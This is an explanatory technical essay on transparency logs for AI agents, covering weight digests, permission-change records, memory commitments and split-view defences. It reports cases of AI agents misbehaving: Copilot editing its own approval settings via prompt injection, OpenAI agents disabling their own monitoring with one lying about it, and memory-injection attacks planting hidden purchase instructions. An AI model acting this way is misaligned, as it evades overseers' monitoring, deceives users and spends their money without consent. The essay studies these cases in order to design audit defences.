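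Sharif's draft describes a method that is useful when an update retrains only part of a model. The operator hashes each layer separately and combines the hashes in a Merkle tree, whose root serves as the digest of the weights. If the operator retrains two of 96 layers, it can publish all 96 layer digests from before and after the update, and readers can see which two changed.

Software can write such records automatically. Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller (*Atlas*, 2025) built a prototype at Intel Labs that creates a signed record whenever a training system transforms a model. Each record contains digests of the inputs and outputs, plus the digests of the records for those inputs, and goes into an extended version of Rekor. They tried it on further training of BERT, a small language model, and of a model that ranks search results. In preliminary tests it added less than 8% to training time.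 An auditor can use the log to trace a model's ancestry, but it contains digests rather than files, so the auditor has to get the files from somebody to rebuild anything. Spoczynski and colleagues expect model vendors or independent parties to run the log and assume that whoever runs it is honest, so they don't deal with an operator that runs its own log and cheats.

### Secret weights

Many operators keep their weights secret, and publishing a digest hardly endangers that secrecy, because nobody can reconstruct or guess a file of many gigabytes from 32 bytes. But if an operator quietly runs someone else's published model unmodified, anyone can hash the public files and notice the match. Other fields reveal more to competitors, including how often the operator retrains, whether it went back to an old version, and which of its agents share a model. A short prompt template is also easier to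 guess than weights, so an outsider might find its wording by hashing likely candidates.

However, a digest of secret weights is of limited use to outsiders. The customer can count the changes to agent A and check whether the evaluation report contains the digest W3, but she can't tell whether W3 is the digest of a language model or of an unrelated file. If the operator later has to hand over the files, for example in a lawsuit, the recipient can use the digest to check whether they are the ones the operator logged.

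To check more than this while the weights stay secret, customers need either someone they trust to inspect the files or hardware that can verify them. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) takes the second approach. Its prototype lets the owner of a private adapter and the client who wants to use it each check the server's software before either sends it anything secret. Both can confirm that the server will apply the intended adapter to the agreed base model and tokenizer, though the client never sees the adapter.

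### Tang's proposal

In August 2026 Audrey Tang, formerly Taiwan's digital minister, proposed keeping weights secret at first but letting the public check them later. AI companies would put a digest of each deployed snapshot in the model's name, so that two different models could not both be called "Model 4.5". They would make the model deterministic, so that the same input always produces the same output, and run their published safety tests inside isolated hardware that keeps complete transcripts. They would also place an exact copy of the deployed system in escrow and commit to conditions for its release. While the copy remains secret, a company could use zero-knowledge proofs, which demonstrate a fact without revealing the data behind it, to show that the model in escrow produced a particular answer.

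The digest in the name would help only if it covered more than the weights. Neither the three changes behind the Claude Code complaints nor the edits to Grok's prompt affected the weights. A digest of the whole bundle would have changed each time, and customers could have seen the new name at once. The software that serves the model would have to compute the name from the files it has loaded, because an operator that could set the name by hand could keep the old one. Including memory would be awkward because the name would then change with almost every conversation.

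Recording the safety tests would make it hard for a company to test one model and release another under the same digest. But the company could still run the tests ten times and publish the best transcript. Readers would notice the other nine runs only if the company logged the start of every run, before it knew the result.

The escrow could provide much stronger evidence because the outputs are deterministic. If the customer saves her March requests to agent A and its answers, she can rerun the requests once the operator releases W3. A different answer would suggest that something other than the logged version produced the original. She would also need everything else that shaped the original answer, including the template, the agent's memory at the time and the results from its tools, as well as compatible software and hardware.

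She might also wait years for the weights. Tang's example of a release condition is that public models already surpass the escrowed one on every risk the company tracks, so a single dangerous ability could delay the release. In the meantime, an escrow holder with suitable computers could rerun customers' saved requests without giving anyone the weights.

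## Recording a change of permissions

Permissions are harder to log than weights because no single file contains them. They also often change while the agent is working, at the request of a user, a service or the agent itself.

### Where an agent's permissions live

Entry 7 in agent A's log says that it may send mail. Whether a message actually goes out depends on several separate controls:

| Control | What it decides | How it might change during a task |
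|---|---|---|
| Access token, a credential from a service such as a mail provider | Which of the service's functions the agent can use, and until when | The user lets the agent send mail as well as read it |
| Tool list | Which programs the agent can call | The user connects a calendar |
| Approval settings | Which calls need a person's consent first | The user tires of the prompts and allows everything |
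| Sandbox rules | Which files and network addresses the agent's programs can reach | The user opens another folder |
| Authority passed to a sub-agent | What a helper agent can do on the first agent's behalf | The agent lends out its permission to make payments |

Approval settings affect security. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* calls user confirmation the primary defence against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads.

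Microsoft's code editor VS Code has most of these controls, and they are hard to summarise. According to its documentation page *Understand trust and safety for AI agents*, making a tool available and approving one use of it are separate decisions. Even in manual approval mode, some actions run without a prompt because rules or saved approvals already allow them. The sandbox covers certain processes but not every tool, and VS Code's security guide adds that stored credentials can extend an agent's access beyond the project folder. An entry of "sandbox on, manual approval" could therefore be true and still leave a reader unsure what the agent could do. The entry should include the rules and saved approvals themselves, or at least their digest.

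These settings can also change quickly. VS Code's *Manage approvals and permissions* describes a typed command that turns off approvals for one session and another that restores them. An operator that logged the settings once a day could miss both changes.

Some permission changes are a sign of good security. A careful operator gives an agent few permissions at the start and adds others when a task needs them. This produces far more log entries than carelessly granting everything on the first day, so the number of entries is a poor measure of risk.

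### Replaying a morning's permissions

*An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes a format for recording permission changes. It was published in May as a draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Its "authorization transition record" contains the previous state, the new state, the event that triggered the change, and the actor responsible. The record covers grants, approvals, narrowing, revocation and expiry.

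Suppose agent A books a train journey for the customer on 14 March. It starts with access to her mail and calendar, and the log gains four records:

| Time | Previous state | New state | Trigger | Responsible actor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | mail, calendar | mail, calendar, web | Request for network access | Customer |
| 10:04 | mail, calendar, web | mail, calendar, web, payments | Approval of a purchase | Customer |
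| 10:15 | mail, calendar, web, payments | mail, calendar, web | Expiry | Payment service |
| 10:21 | mail, calendar, web | calendar, web | Security alert | Operator's employee |

The customer later finds two payments on her statement, at 10:12 and 10:17. To check them, she starts from the first state and applies every record up to the minute in question:

```
10:12   first two records     mail, calendar, web, payments
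10:17   first three records   mail, calendar, web
```

The agent had permission for the first payment, but apparently not for the second.

Like the previous-weights field in entry 8, the previous-state field helps the customer notice missing records. If the 10:15 record were missing, the 10:21 record would start from a state without payments, although the last state she knew of included them. This check fails if the operator leaves out both the grant at 10:04 and its expiry at 10:15, because the two remaining records are consistent with each other.

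Delegation might still explain the 10:17 payment. Kuehlewind and Birkholz's draft uses a separate delegation record for authority that one agent passes to another. If agent A lent its payment permission to a sub-agent at 10:06, with an expiry time of 10:30, the sub-agent could have made the payment. Whether it was entitled to do so depends on whether its permission ended when agent A's did. The draft's sample delegation record includes an expiry time but has no rule for this case, so an agent's log would need an explicit one.

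The draft's sample records all belong to one task, but they are inconsistent. An agent creates a calendar event at 10:00, passes on permission to send email at 10:01, and gets the user's approval to write to the calendar at 10:02. According to the records, the agent wrote to the calendar two minutes before the user approved it, and passed on a permission that no record shows it had. The records are only meant to illustrate the format, and the mismatch is probably an accident. In a real log, an auditor would have to find out whether the agent broke the rules, a record was missing, or two computers' clocks disagreed.

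### Statements, policies and receipts

Kuehlewind and Birkholz would put important records in a log that follows SCITT, short for Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust. The IETF published this standard as RFC 9943 in June 2026. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues (2026), in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, wrote it with software suppliers in mind, but a statement can be about anything, including an agent. Logging one takes three steps:

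1. The issuer, for example agent A's operator, signs the statement together with a header that identifies the issuer and the subject. If every statement about agent A uses the same subject, readers can collect them all.
2. The log's server checks the signature and applies the registration policy, which is the log's set of rules for accepting statements.
3. The server adds the statement to the log and returns a receipt, a signed proof of inclusion that anyone with the log's public key can check offline.

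The server must add the statement to the log before it releases the receipt, so a receipt proves that the entry exists. The older certificate logs issue only a promise to add the entry.

A registration policy could catch some of the problems in the train example. SCITT allows the server to examine a statement's contents and compare them with the current log. The server could then reject a record whose previous state differs from the last logged state, or a payment permission without the customer's signature. The policy is also an entry in the log, so the log's operator can't relax it without leaving a trace, and auditors can repeat the checks.

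The policy should also deal with order, because by default SCITT doesn't guarantee that statements appear in the log in the order their issuers made them. If the 10:15 expiry reached the log before the 10:04 approval, a customer who replayed the entries in log order would conclude that agent A could still make payments. The rule about matching states would prevent this, because the server would reject the expiry until it had the approval.

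Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that none of this stops an issuer from making false statements or withholding true ones. They advise readers not to accept a statement without a receipt from a log they trust. This advice could be effective for permissions. If the customer's mail provider refused to honour any new permission without a receipt, an unlogged grant would not work there. However, the provider would have to cooperate, and this approach would not help with sandbox rules or approval settings that the operator enforces itself.

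The standard also does not specify how readers find out about new statements. The log could accurately record the payment permission, but a customer might learn of it only when her bank statement arrives.

### A log of agents without their permissions

*AGTP Transparency Log Protocol* (Hood, 2026) proposes a log designed for agents from the start. The log combines the Merkle tree from certificate logs with SCITT receipts. The protocol belongs to a proposed family of standards called the Agent Transfer Protocol. Every log that follows the protocol must accept five kinds of event: an agent's creation, suspension, reinstatement, deprecation and revocation.

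A change of permissions is not one of the five types of event that platforms must log. Platforms may log other registered types, but a log with only the required five would have gained no entries during agent A's train booking, because the agent already existed and stayed active all morning. A mail provider could still learn from such a log that an operator had withdrawn an agent altogether.

Parts of the design are unfinished. For example, the log entry for a new agent must contain the agent's ID, which is a digest of its founding document. The draft also requires the platform to put the log's receipt for that entry into the document before computing the ID. The platform can't do both, because it gets the receipt only after submitting an entry that already contains the ID.

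Hood's draft and the one by Kuehlewind and Birkholz are individual proposals, which anyone can submit to the IETF. The IETF has endorsed neither, whereas SCITT went through its consensus process. Drafts expire after six months unless renewed, and Hood's May version was due to expire on 27 November 2026. Kuehlewind and Birkholz revised theirs in September as *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (2026). In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (2026), Kuehlewind had also asked the IETF for a session on forming a working group.

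### Who should sign

The two drafts differ on who should write the records. Hood gives the job to the platform, the system that creates and governs the agent, and forbids anyone else to submit entries. The agent never holds the signing key, so it can't forge or omit records of its own history. Kuehlewind and Birkholz want several parties to record what they see. The user's side records approvals, the agent records its actions and delegations, and each outside service records the requests it receives. A separate auditing service then signs the records and sends them to the log.

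For permissions, the realistic signers are the agent, its platform and the service that enforces the permission, such as the mail provider. How far readers can rely on each signature depends on the culprit:

| Culprit | Agent signs | Platform signs | Enforcing service signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside attacker who hijacks the agent | The attacker can make the agent sign false records | Reliable unless the attacker also breaks into the platform | Reliable, and shows how the attacker used the access |
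| Insider at the operator | An insider who can reach the agent's key can forge records | An insider who can reach the platform's key can forge or skip records | The insider can't alter the record, but the change may look routine |
| Operator | The operator controls the agent's key | The operator controls the platform's key | Reliable only if another company runs the service |
| The agent itself | The agent can omit or misdescribe a change | Reliable if the agent can't reach the key or the logging software | Reliable for the permissions this service enforces |

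Hood's rule is sensible if the agent is the main worry, but for people who don't trust the operator, it only moves the key from one of the operator's systems to another. Hood says a compromised platform could backdate statements, refuse to log valid ones, invent an agent or show different logs to different readers. The draft leaves the details of outside witnesses and monitors to a later version. Outsiders can't submit entries, so a mail provider that saw something different couldn't add its version to the log.

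The enforcing service is the best signer where one exists. The mail provider knows which permissions it attached to agent A's token and which requests came in, whatever the agent or its operator reports. But it can't see sandbox rules on the operator's servers, and it may not know whether the customer approved a grant. It could also belong to the same company as the agent's operator, as when Google or Microsoft connects its own agent to its mail service. Kuehlewind and Birkholz concede that their design can't handle a service that refuses to keep records, or operators who collude across all the roles.

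Their September revision also allows each agent to keep its own record store and send copies to the agents it deals with. This is easier to set up, but they note that it requires more trust in whoever runs the agent.

When a grant depends on the customer's consent, her device should also sign, just as the approvers of new weights should sign for themselves. The payment permission at 10:04 would then need two signatures, hers and the payment service's, and the operator alone could not produce either. Her signature would show that she agreed to the text on her screen, so the record should include that text or its digest.

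### An assistant that could change its own approval settings

In August 2025, Microsoft published *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability*, an official vulnerability record for its coding assistant, GitHub Copilot. The record rates the flaw at 7.8 out of 10 and says it let an attacker run code on the user's computer. It lists Visual Studio 2022 versions from 17.14.0 up to, but not including, 17.14.12 as affected, but doesn't mention permissions. Embrace The Red's *GitHub Copilot*, a security researcher's account of the discovery, explains that the assistant could edit the settings that determined whether it had to ask before acting. An attacker could exploit this through text the assistant read.

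A log that Microsoft kept of its own releases would have missed the change because it happened in a settings file on the user's machine. A log of permission changes could have recorded that the setting went from "approval required" to "approval not required" and that the assistant made the change. It would not have identified the attacker unless the trigger field pointed to the text the assistant had just read.

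The record would also have had to leave the computer before the new setting took effect, because once the assistant could run commands without asking, an attacker could have used it to stop the logging software. It is safer to prevent the assistant from changing the settings and to use the log to check that this restriction works.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October 2026, OpenAI reported two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the systems that monitored them. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the first agent turned off automatic alerts to the security team while making a repair on 3 October. Someone had earlier told it not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and it applied that instruction to the alerts. In the second case, which OpenAI discovered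 on 6 October, an agent was moving a program to a new setup. It removed the monitoring to match an example it was copying, then told the user it had not.

The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other agents start software with monitoring switched off. OpenAI said this could be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation.

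A log of permission grants would probably have missed both cases. The reports describe no new token or tool, and the agents seem to have used access they already had for their coding work. The changes would show up only if the log recorded monitoring as part of the agent's permissions, with states such as "alerts on" and "alerts off". Including monitoring seems right, since an unmonitored agent can do things that a monitored one can't.

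The choice of signer would have mattered most in the second case. If the agent had written the record, the log might have preserved its false denial. A record from the platform or the monitoring system would have contradicted the agent, and the user could have discovered the lie by checking the log.

In the first case, the agent might have entered "user instruction" in the trigger field in good faith and still misled readers. A reader could spot the mistake only by comparing the change with the instruction, which was about messages during a search. The trigger field should therefore identify the exact instruction, for example by its digest, so that an auditor with access to the conversation can judge whether the instruction justified the change.

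### Tools that change after approval

An agent's effective permissions can also grow when nobody grants it new ones. Many agents use tools from outside suppliers. The supplier's server sends the agent each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and a list of inputs. The model relies on the description to decide when to call the tool and what to send it.

Agent A's entry 5, for instance, records that the agent can call a calendar tool. Suppose the customer approved this tool on 5 March, when it was described as adding events to her calendar. On 20 March, the supplier changes the description to request the text of recent emails as well, supposedly to find the details of meetings. Agent A can already read her mail, so it may start sending her messages to the supplier. Its token, tool list, approval settings and sandbox rules have not changed. A transition record would therefore have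 identical previous and new states, so the platform would have no reason to create one.

This is a version of the problem Zhang and Zhang raised about consent, where a rewritten tool keeps its old name. To make the change visible, entry 5 would have to include a digest of the tool's description and input list. The platform could recompute the digest each time it fetched the tool, log any difference, and ask the customer again before the next call. She would need to see the old and new wording side by side, since she couldn't tell from the digests what had changed.

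It would help if the supplier signed each description too. A customer who received a special version could then prove what the supplier had sent her. The supplier could still change the program without changing its description. If the tool runs on the operator's servers, the platform can log a digest of the program. If it runs on the supplier's servers, agent A's log can record only what the agent sent and what came back, and the supplier would need its own log.

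## Recording memory changes without publishing the memory

Entry 6 in agent A's log gives the digest of one customer's memory file, which the agent may rewrite several times in a single conversation. Customers share the same weights, but each has a separate memory. A log of memory changes therefore needs far more entries than a log of weight changes, and most of them concern someone's private life. Customers may also demand that the operator delete a note, which is hard to reconcile with a log designed to prevent removals.

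A bare digest doesn't keep a memory note secret, because a short note is easy to guess. Anyone who suspects that a customer's memory contains the note "allergic to penicillin" can hash that text and look for a match in the log.

Messaging companies have dealt with a similar problem. When Alice writes to Bob on an encrypted service, the company tells her phone which public key belongs to Bob. If the company or an intruder substituted another key, they could read her messages. Key transparency lists everybody's keys in a structure that Bob's phone can check, so he can discover a false key in his name. WhatsApp launched its version in April 2023 (Meta, 2023). Apple's version, described in *Advancing iMessage security*, is based on a research design called CONIKS, and its log receives more than two billion entries a week. The largest web certificate logs took about four years to collect that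 many.

### Why a plain log can leave entries out

Suppose a log covers a million agents and contains seven entries about one customer's agent. She asks for all of them, but the server sends only six, each with a valid inclusion proof. The proofs don't reveal that an entry is missing. To rule out an omission, she would have to download the whole log, including everybody else's entries.

A verifiable map avoids this by giving every item a fixed place, so the server can also prove a place is empty. *Key Transparency Protocol* (McMillion and Linker, 2026), a draft standard that an IETF working group is still revising, specifies such a map. Each user has a label, such as a phone number, and each change to the label's value creates a new version, numbered from 0. For agents, the label could be "agent A, customer 4417, memory". A function turns the label and version number into a string of bits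 that gives the item's position in a tree. A reader goes left for each 0 and right for each 1.

Here is a tiny map with three-bit positions (real ones have hundreds of bits). It contains two versions of the customer's memory and two items about other people:

```
                  map root
                /          \
              0              1
            /   \          /   \
         001    010    (empty)   11
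        other  version 0        /   \
                             110     111
                          version 1  other
```

Suppose version 2 would belong at 101. The path goes right, then left, and ends at an empty place. To prove this place is empty, the server sends the digests of branches 0 and 11, and the customer computes the map root using a string of zeros for the empty place. If version 2 were there, its digest would replace the zeros and the root would be different. Suppose version 3 would belong at 011. That path ends at version 0's leaf, so version 3 isn't in the map either.

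To find the latest version, the customer's software checks versions 0, 1, 3, 7 and so on until one is missing, then does a binary search between the last version it found and the missing one. Here it finds versions 0 and 1 but not 3, then checks 2 and finds that missing too, so version 1 is the latest. If the latest were version 10,000, the software would need 28 lookups. Every reader follows the same sequence, which prevents the server from proving different latest versions to two people who hold the same map root.

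If the operator removed version 1 from the map, the new map would be identical to one that had never contained it. McMillion and Linker therefore put each new map root, with a timestamp, into an ordinary append-only log. The customer can use the map to find her own items and the log to check that the operator hasn't discarded old maps.

### Lookup, update and history

A lookup proof shows the current value under a label. According to WhatsApp's *Key Transparency Overview* (2023), the app requests two such proofs when a user opens a contact's encryption page, one for the contact's key and one for the user's own.

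An update proof shows that the server added a new version correctly. In the IETF protocol, the label's owner checks that the previous version was the latest until the change and that the new one was the latest afterwards. *Key Transparency Architecture* (McMillion, 2026) allows for services that change a value automatically and inform the owner later. Agent memory would usually work like this, because the agent writes the note and the customer's phone checks the entry afterwards.

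A history proof covers all versions of an entry. Without one, a lookup on Wednesday would not show a note that somebody planted on Monday and removed on Tuesday. WhatsApp described history requests in August 2023 but had not yet enabled them in its app. An agent's log would almost certainly need them, because a note can influence a purchase and then disappear.

These proofs are useful only if somebody requests them regularly. Apple's devices do this automatically, periodically checking the account's listed keys against the map and against a record in encrypted storage that Apple cannot read. An agent's customer could do the same with a phone that saves the latest version number and commitment after every conversation.

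### Three notes, one changed

The value under the customer's label should be a salted commitment, which identifies her memory without revealing it. The operator hashes the memory together with a salt, a long random string that it keeps secret from outsiders. Someone who guesses the text can't confirm the guess without the salt. Like any published digest, the commitment also stops the operator from presenting different text later.

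Suppose the memory contains three notes on 20 March:

```
note 1   prefers window seats               salt s1
note 2   sister's birthday is 2 June        salt s2
note 3   confirm every purchase with her    salt s3
```

The operator computes a salted digest for each note and combines them in a Merkle tree. It then commits to the root of that tree, using another salt, r0:

```
c1   = H(0x00 ‖ s1 ‖ note 1)       (c2 and c3 in the same way)
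c12  = H(0x01 ‖ c1 ‖ c2)
mem0 = H(0x01 ‖ c12 ‖ c3)
K0   = H(r0 ‖ label ‖ version 0 ‖ mem0)
```

Only K0 goes into the map. On 21 March, the agent replaces note 3 with "likes fast checkout, skip the confirmation". The operator chooses new salts, s4 for the note and r1 for the commitment:

```
c4   = H(0x00 ‖ s4 ‖ new note 3)
mem1 = H(0x01 ‖ c12 ‖ c4)
K1   = H(r1 ‖ label ‖ version 1 ‖ mem1)
```

McMillion and Linker use HMAC, a standard way of hashing with a key, for the final step, but the idea is the same. The customer's phone downloads the notes and salts, recomputes K1, and compares it with the value in the map. The unchanged c12 also shows that only note 3 changed. To an outsider, K0 and K1 look like unrelated random strings, so one changed note looks the same as a complete rewrite.

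If she later disputes a purchase, she can show the bank the new note 3, s4, c12, r1, the label and the version number. The bank can then compute K1 and confirm that the note was in this version of the memory without learning about her sister. Each note has its own salt because, with a single salt for the whole memory, the bank could test guesses about the other notes.

*MemMark* (2026), a research design for watermarking agent memory, uses a similar commitment for each decision about what to store. It adds a random value to each one and gathers a session's commitments in a Merkle tree with a signed root. The signed record also contains the user's ID, so publishing these records would reveal who used which agent and when.

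### Hiding which agents exist

The labels need protection too. If the map's positions were plain hashes of the labels, anyone with a list of customer names could hash each one and see who had an agent. The operator could mix a secret key into the hash, but then nobody else could check the positions. The operator could tell a customer that her memory was at one position, tell her lawyer that it was at another, and maintain a different history at each.

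A verifiable random function, or VRF, solves both problems. The operator uses a private key to compute a random-looking position from the label and version number, and a proof that the position is correct. Anyone with the matching public key and the label can check the proof, and only one position can pass for each label and version. Without the private key, outsiders can't compute positions for a list of names. Successive versions also go to unrelated positions, so they can't follow one customer's memory from version to version. WhatsApp and Apple both use VRFs to hide their users' identifiers.

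The operator still knows every label. Anyone who stole its VRF key could learn which customers had agents and how many times each memory had changed, but not what the notes said.

### Deleting a note

Suppose the customer asks the operator on 2 April to delete the note about her sister's birthday. The agent removes it from the current memory, which creates version 2. But the note was also part of versions 0 and 1, whose commitments must stay in the log. The operator destroys the note's text and its salt, s2, and keeps only the digest c2. The customer can still verify the other notes in the old versions, because the calculation needs c2 rather than the note. Nobody can recover the birthday by hashing all 366 possible dates, since each test would require the missing salt.

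If she closes her account, the operator can destroy all the notes and salts, including r0 and r1, leaving only the commitments and their positions. McMillion notes that the operator can do this immediately but must keep the positions until the log entries that depend on them expire. If the entries never expire, the operator would keep the positions forever.

WhatsApp overwrites a deleted key with a fixed value, called a tombstone, and leaves the old digest in place, so its app has to accept that digest without recomputing it. The app also requires everything older than a tombstone to be a tombstone, which prevents the company from deleting a recent entry while keeping older ones. This rule would be too strict for an agent's memory, because a customer who wanted to delete one note would have to delete every older note too.

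The log should record each deletion separately, with a signature from the customer's device. Otherwise, the operator could plant a note, let the agent act on it, and then destroy the text and salt, claiming that the customer had asked for this. *MemLineage* (2026), a prototype for agent memory, has some of the parts needed. It signs each memory entry with the responsible party's key and puts the entry's digest in a Merkle log that explicitly marks deletions.

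Once the salt is deleted, it is also impossible to prove what the note said, unless the customer has kept her own copy of the text and salt. Anyone who obtains that copy can link it to the log again.

### Whether the remaining digest is personal data

Under European data protection law, destroying the salt helps but does not settle whether the remaining digest is personal data. The most relevant guidance is *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators. The guidelines cover blockchains, which are append-only records shared among many computers, and parts of the guidelines don't apply to a chain that one company runs for itself. But the EDPB says its protective measures could be useful for any blockchain with personal data, and a transparency log has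 the same difficulty with deletion.

For the methods that an agent's log might use, the guidelines say roughly the following:

| What stays in the log | The EDPB's view |
|---|---|
| Unsalted digest | Generally not enough protection on a public blockchain |
| Salted digest, salt kept | Still personal data |
| Salted digest, salt destroyed | Should no longer be linkable to the original, if the salt never leaked and the hash function holds |
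| Perfectly hiding commitment, data and salt destroyed | "Useless": nobody can recover or recognise the original |

Even unlimited computing power can't uncover the text behind a perfectly hiding commitment, because every possible text would fit it with some choice of salt. The HMAC commitments in the IETF draft aren't guaranteed to hide perfectly, since their secrecy depends on the strength of the hash function. Pedersen commitments, a well-known alternative, hide perfectly, but an operator with a large quantum computer could open one to a different text, which would defeat the purpose of logging it.

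The EDPB doesn't treat any of these methods as a safe harbour. It advises against putting personal data on a blockchain, even in hashed form, but says a keyed hash or commitment is the better choice where some record is necessary. Some respondents to its public consultation asked it to recognise specific cryptographic methods as fully compliant. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) listed these requests as misinterpretations of its draft.

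The answer may also depend on who holds the digest. The law firm Sidley's summary, *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026), reports that the EDPB now proposes to treat the same data as personal for one party and anonymous for another, depending on what each can realistically do with it. On that view, K1 could be personal data for an operator that has the salt and anonymous for a stranger who doesn't.

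The position in the map may be harder to anonymize than the commitment. Even after destroying every salt, the operator can use its VRF key to recompute the position from the customer's label. The position therefore probably remains personal data for the operator until it expires from the log. An operator could reduce this problem by using a random account number in the label and destroying the link between that number and the customer when she leaves.

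### What each party can check

With this design, the customer can check much more than anyone else:

| Party | What it can check |
|---|---|
| Customer | Whether the notes she received match each version's commitment, and which notes changed |
| Someone to whom she reveals one note | Whether that note was in a particular version |
| Outside auditor | Whether the operator built the map and log correctly |
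| Public | Whether something in the map changed, but not whose memory or what it says |

Her check covers the notes that the operator sends her, but as with weights, the agent may load something different. Messaging protects users better because Alice's phone looks up Bob's key in the map before using it, so a false key can deceive her only if it appears there.

Outsiders can learn from the timing of memory changes even if the log leaves out the text. An agent tends to write notes while its customer is talking to it, so a burst of changes at 3 a.m. suggests that somebody was awake. A colleague might work out who it was if the log covers a ten-person company, but nobody could easily do so if it covers millions of customers.

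McMillion says that an auditor learns the number of changes, their order and their approximate times. The operator can hide its real update rate by adding fake entries to keep the total constant, but these make the log bigger and prevent the public from counting real changes. The operator can also group changes into batches, which hide an individual well when they are as large as Messenger's. Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025) reports that Messenger publishes a batch about every two minutes, each with hundreds of thousands of new keys.

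If the customer shows her bank a note from version 4,000, the bank also learns from the version number that her agent has changed its memory thousands of times.

### A planted note

A note with a valid commitment can still be harmful. A memory-injection attack is a prompt injection meant to make the agent store hidden text and act on it in a later conversation. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) tested such attacks on several models. In some tests, the model could write to memory through a tool, and in others, a separate program decided what to store. The attacks were designed to plant either a preference that would change the model's answers or an instruction to take some action, and the instructions were harder to plant.

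The researchers then started new conversations to see when the planted preferences resurfaced. The separate memory program retrieved them in 90–95% of cases, depending on the model, when the user's request was closely related to the attacker's goal, but in only 3–8% when the request was unrelated.

These figures measure how often a note was retrieved, not how often the model obeyed it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) measures both the share of attempts that get a malicious instruction into memory and the share of those stored instructions that affect a later answer. If both rates were 50%, a quarter of all attempts would affect a later answer. A memory log records the write whether or not the note affects an answer.

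Suppose agent A's new note 3 came from text hidden on a shopping site. The customer doesn't shop again until 9 April, when the agent buys something without asking her. Her phone requests the history and finds that version 1 lacks version 0's instruction to confirm purchases. Version 1 is missing from the map published at 14:02 on 21 March but appears in the one published at 14:04. Her phone checked those timestamps against its own clock when it fetched the maps, so the operator can't have invented them afterwards.

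The log has narrowed the search from nearly three weeks to a few minutes. If the operator kept a record of what the agent read on 21 March, an investigator can look for the hidden text there. The customer can restore the old note and review everything the agent stored later, in case the planted note influenced it. Without the history, she would probably have started with the conversation on 9 April, which contained no attack.

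But she could not have learned from the log on 21 March that the note was harmful. If she really had liked fast checkout, the agent could have written the same words, and the commitment and proofs would have been just as valid. To recognise the problem, someone had to read the note and know that she had never agreed to it.

*MemLineage* is designed to limit the damage without waiting for a person to notice it. It records which notes came from outside sources and which later notes the model derived from them, and it blocks sensitive actions that rely on either kind. It could have stopped the purchase here if it had traced note 3 back to the shopping site. The tracing algorithm estimates how strongly one note influenced another, so an attack could still succeed if that estimate is too low.

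## Stopping a log from showing different histories to different people

An operator creates a split view when it keeps two versions of its log and shows them to different readers. All the defences depend on someone checking one version against the other, either readers who compare tree heads or outsiders who will sign only one version.

### Two logs that both pass

On 12 March, agent A's operator loads the new weights, W3, for nearly all its customers, but gives one customer altered weights, X3. Her software refuses to work with weights that aren't in the log, so the operator has to show her an entry for X3. It doesn't want anybody else to see that entry, so it writes two versions of entry 8:

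```
for everyone else:   agent A runs weights W3     leaf digest h
for her:             agent A runs weights X3     leaf digest x
```

The first seven entries are the same in both logs. The customer still has root7 from 9 March and asks for a consistency proof. The server sends [g, x, ef, abcd], and she computes:

```
old:  efg   = H(0x01 ‖ ef ‖ g)
      root7 = H(0x01 ‖ abcd ‖ efg)

new:  gx    = H(0x01 ‖ g ‖ x)
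      efgx  = H(0x01 ‖ ef ‖ gx)
      root8 = H(0x01 ‖ abcd ‖ efgx)
```

Both roots match the tree heads she holds. An auditor does the same calculation with h in place of x and gets a different root8, which matches the tree head the operator signed for him. The inclusion proof for entry 8 is [g, ef, abcd] for both of them, because the last leaf has the same neighbours in both trees.

*Think Global, Act Local* (Meiklejohn, Kalinnikov and colleagues, 2020) points out that more proofs from the server won't expose the split, because the server can keep a separate log for each client and give valid proofs from each. The evidence is the pair of tree heads. The operator signed both, and both cover eight entries, but their roots differ, which can't happen in an honest log.

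### Comparing tree heads

The obvious remedy is for readers to swap tree heads, a practice engineers call gossip. Most of the work on gossip concerns web certificates, where the readers are browsers. *Gossiping in CT* (Nordberg, Gillmor and Ritter, 2018), an internet draft that expired that July, proposed three ways to gossip.

In the first, a browser keeps the certificates and logging promises it receives from a website and returns them to that site on later visits, and the site passes them to auditors. If an attacker was impersonating the site during the first visit, the real site will eventually receive the fake certificate. The site learns nothing new about the visitor, since it could already recognise her from its cookies. But the browser must never give this material to another site, because that would reveal which other sites she has visited.

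In the second method, browsers exchange tree heads through websites. A browser gives a website the tree heads it has seen and receives others, and some of them reach an auditor. A tree head doesn't name any website, but a rare one can identify the browser that carries it. Nordberg and colleagues therefore allowed browsers to swap only recent tree heads, and excluded logs that issue them too often. In the third method, the browser sends everything to an auditor that the user trusts with their browsing history. This method is the simplest of the three but gives the user the least privacy.

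*Aggregation-Based Gossip for Certificate Transparency* (Dahlberg, Pulls and colleagues, 2018) proposes moving the comparison out of browsers and into the network. Routers and similar equipment would copy any tree heads that passed through them unencrypted. A separate computer would then use an anonymity network such as Tor to request proof from the log that they all belonged to one history. Because the request would be anonymous, the log's operator couldn't tell who was asking or which network routes were safe to cheat on.

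To estimate how many people this would protect, they traced routes from about 3,500 networks to two log servers over 20 days. If the 32 most influential networks took part, they would cover 31.6% of clients of a Google server and 58.1% of clients of a server run by NORDUnet, a Nordic research network. Coverage was lower for the Google server because Google's servers are spread around the world, so traffic to them crosses fewer networks. Routes changed little during the study, so an unprotected client would probably stay unprotected.

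The method requires tree heads to travel in plain text, which is awkward because most of the internet is moving towards encryption. Dahlberg and colleagues argue that a recent tree head held by many people contains nothing private, which is reasonable for certificate logs. They expected a well-run log to issue about 24 different tree heads a day. An agent log that signed one every second would issue 86,400, and very few customers would hold the same one, so an observer could use tree heads to track customers.

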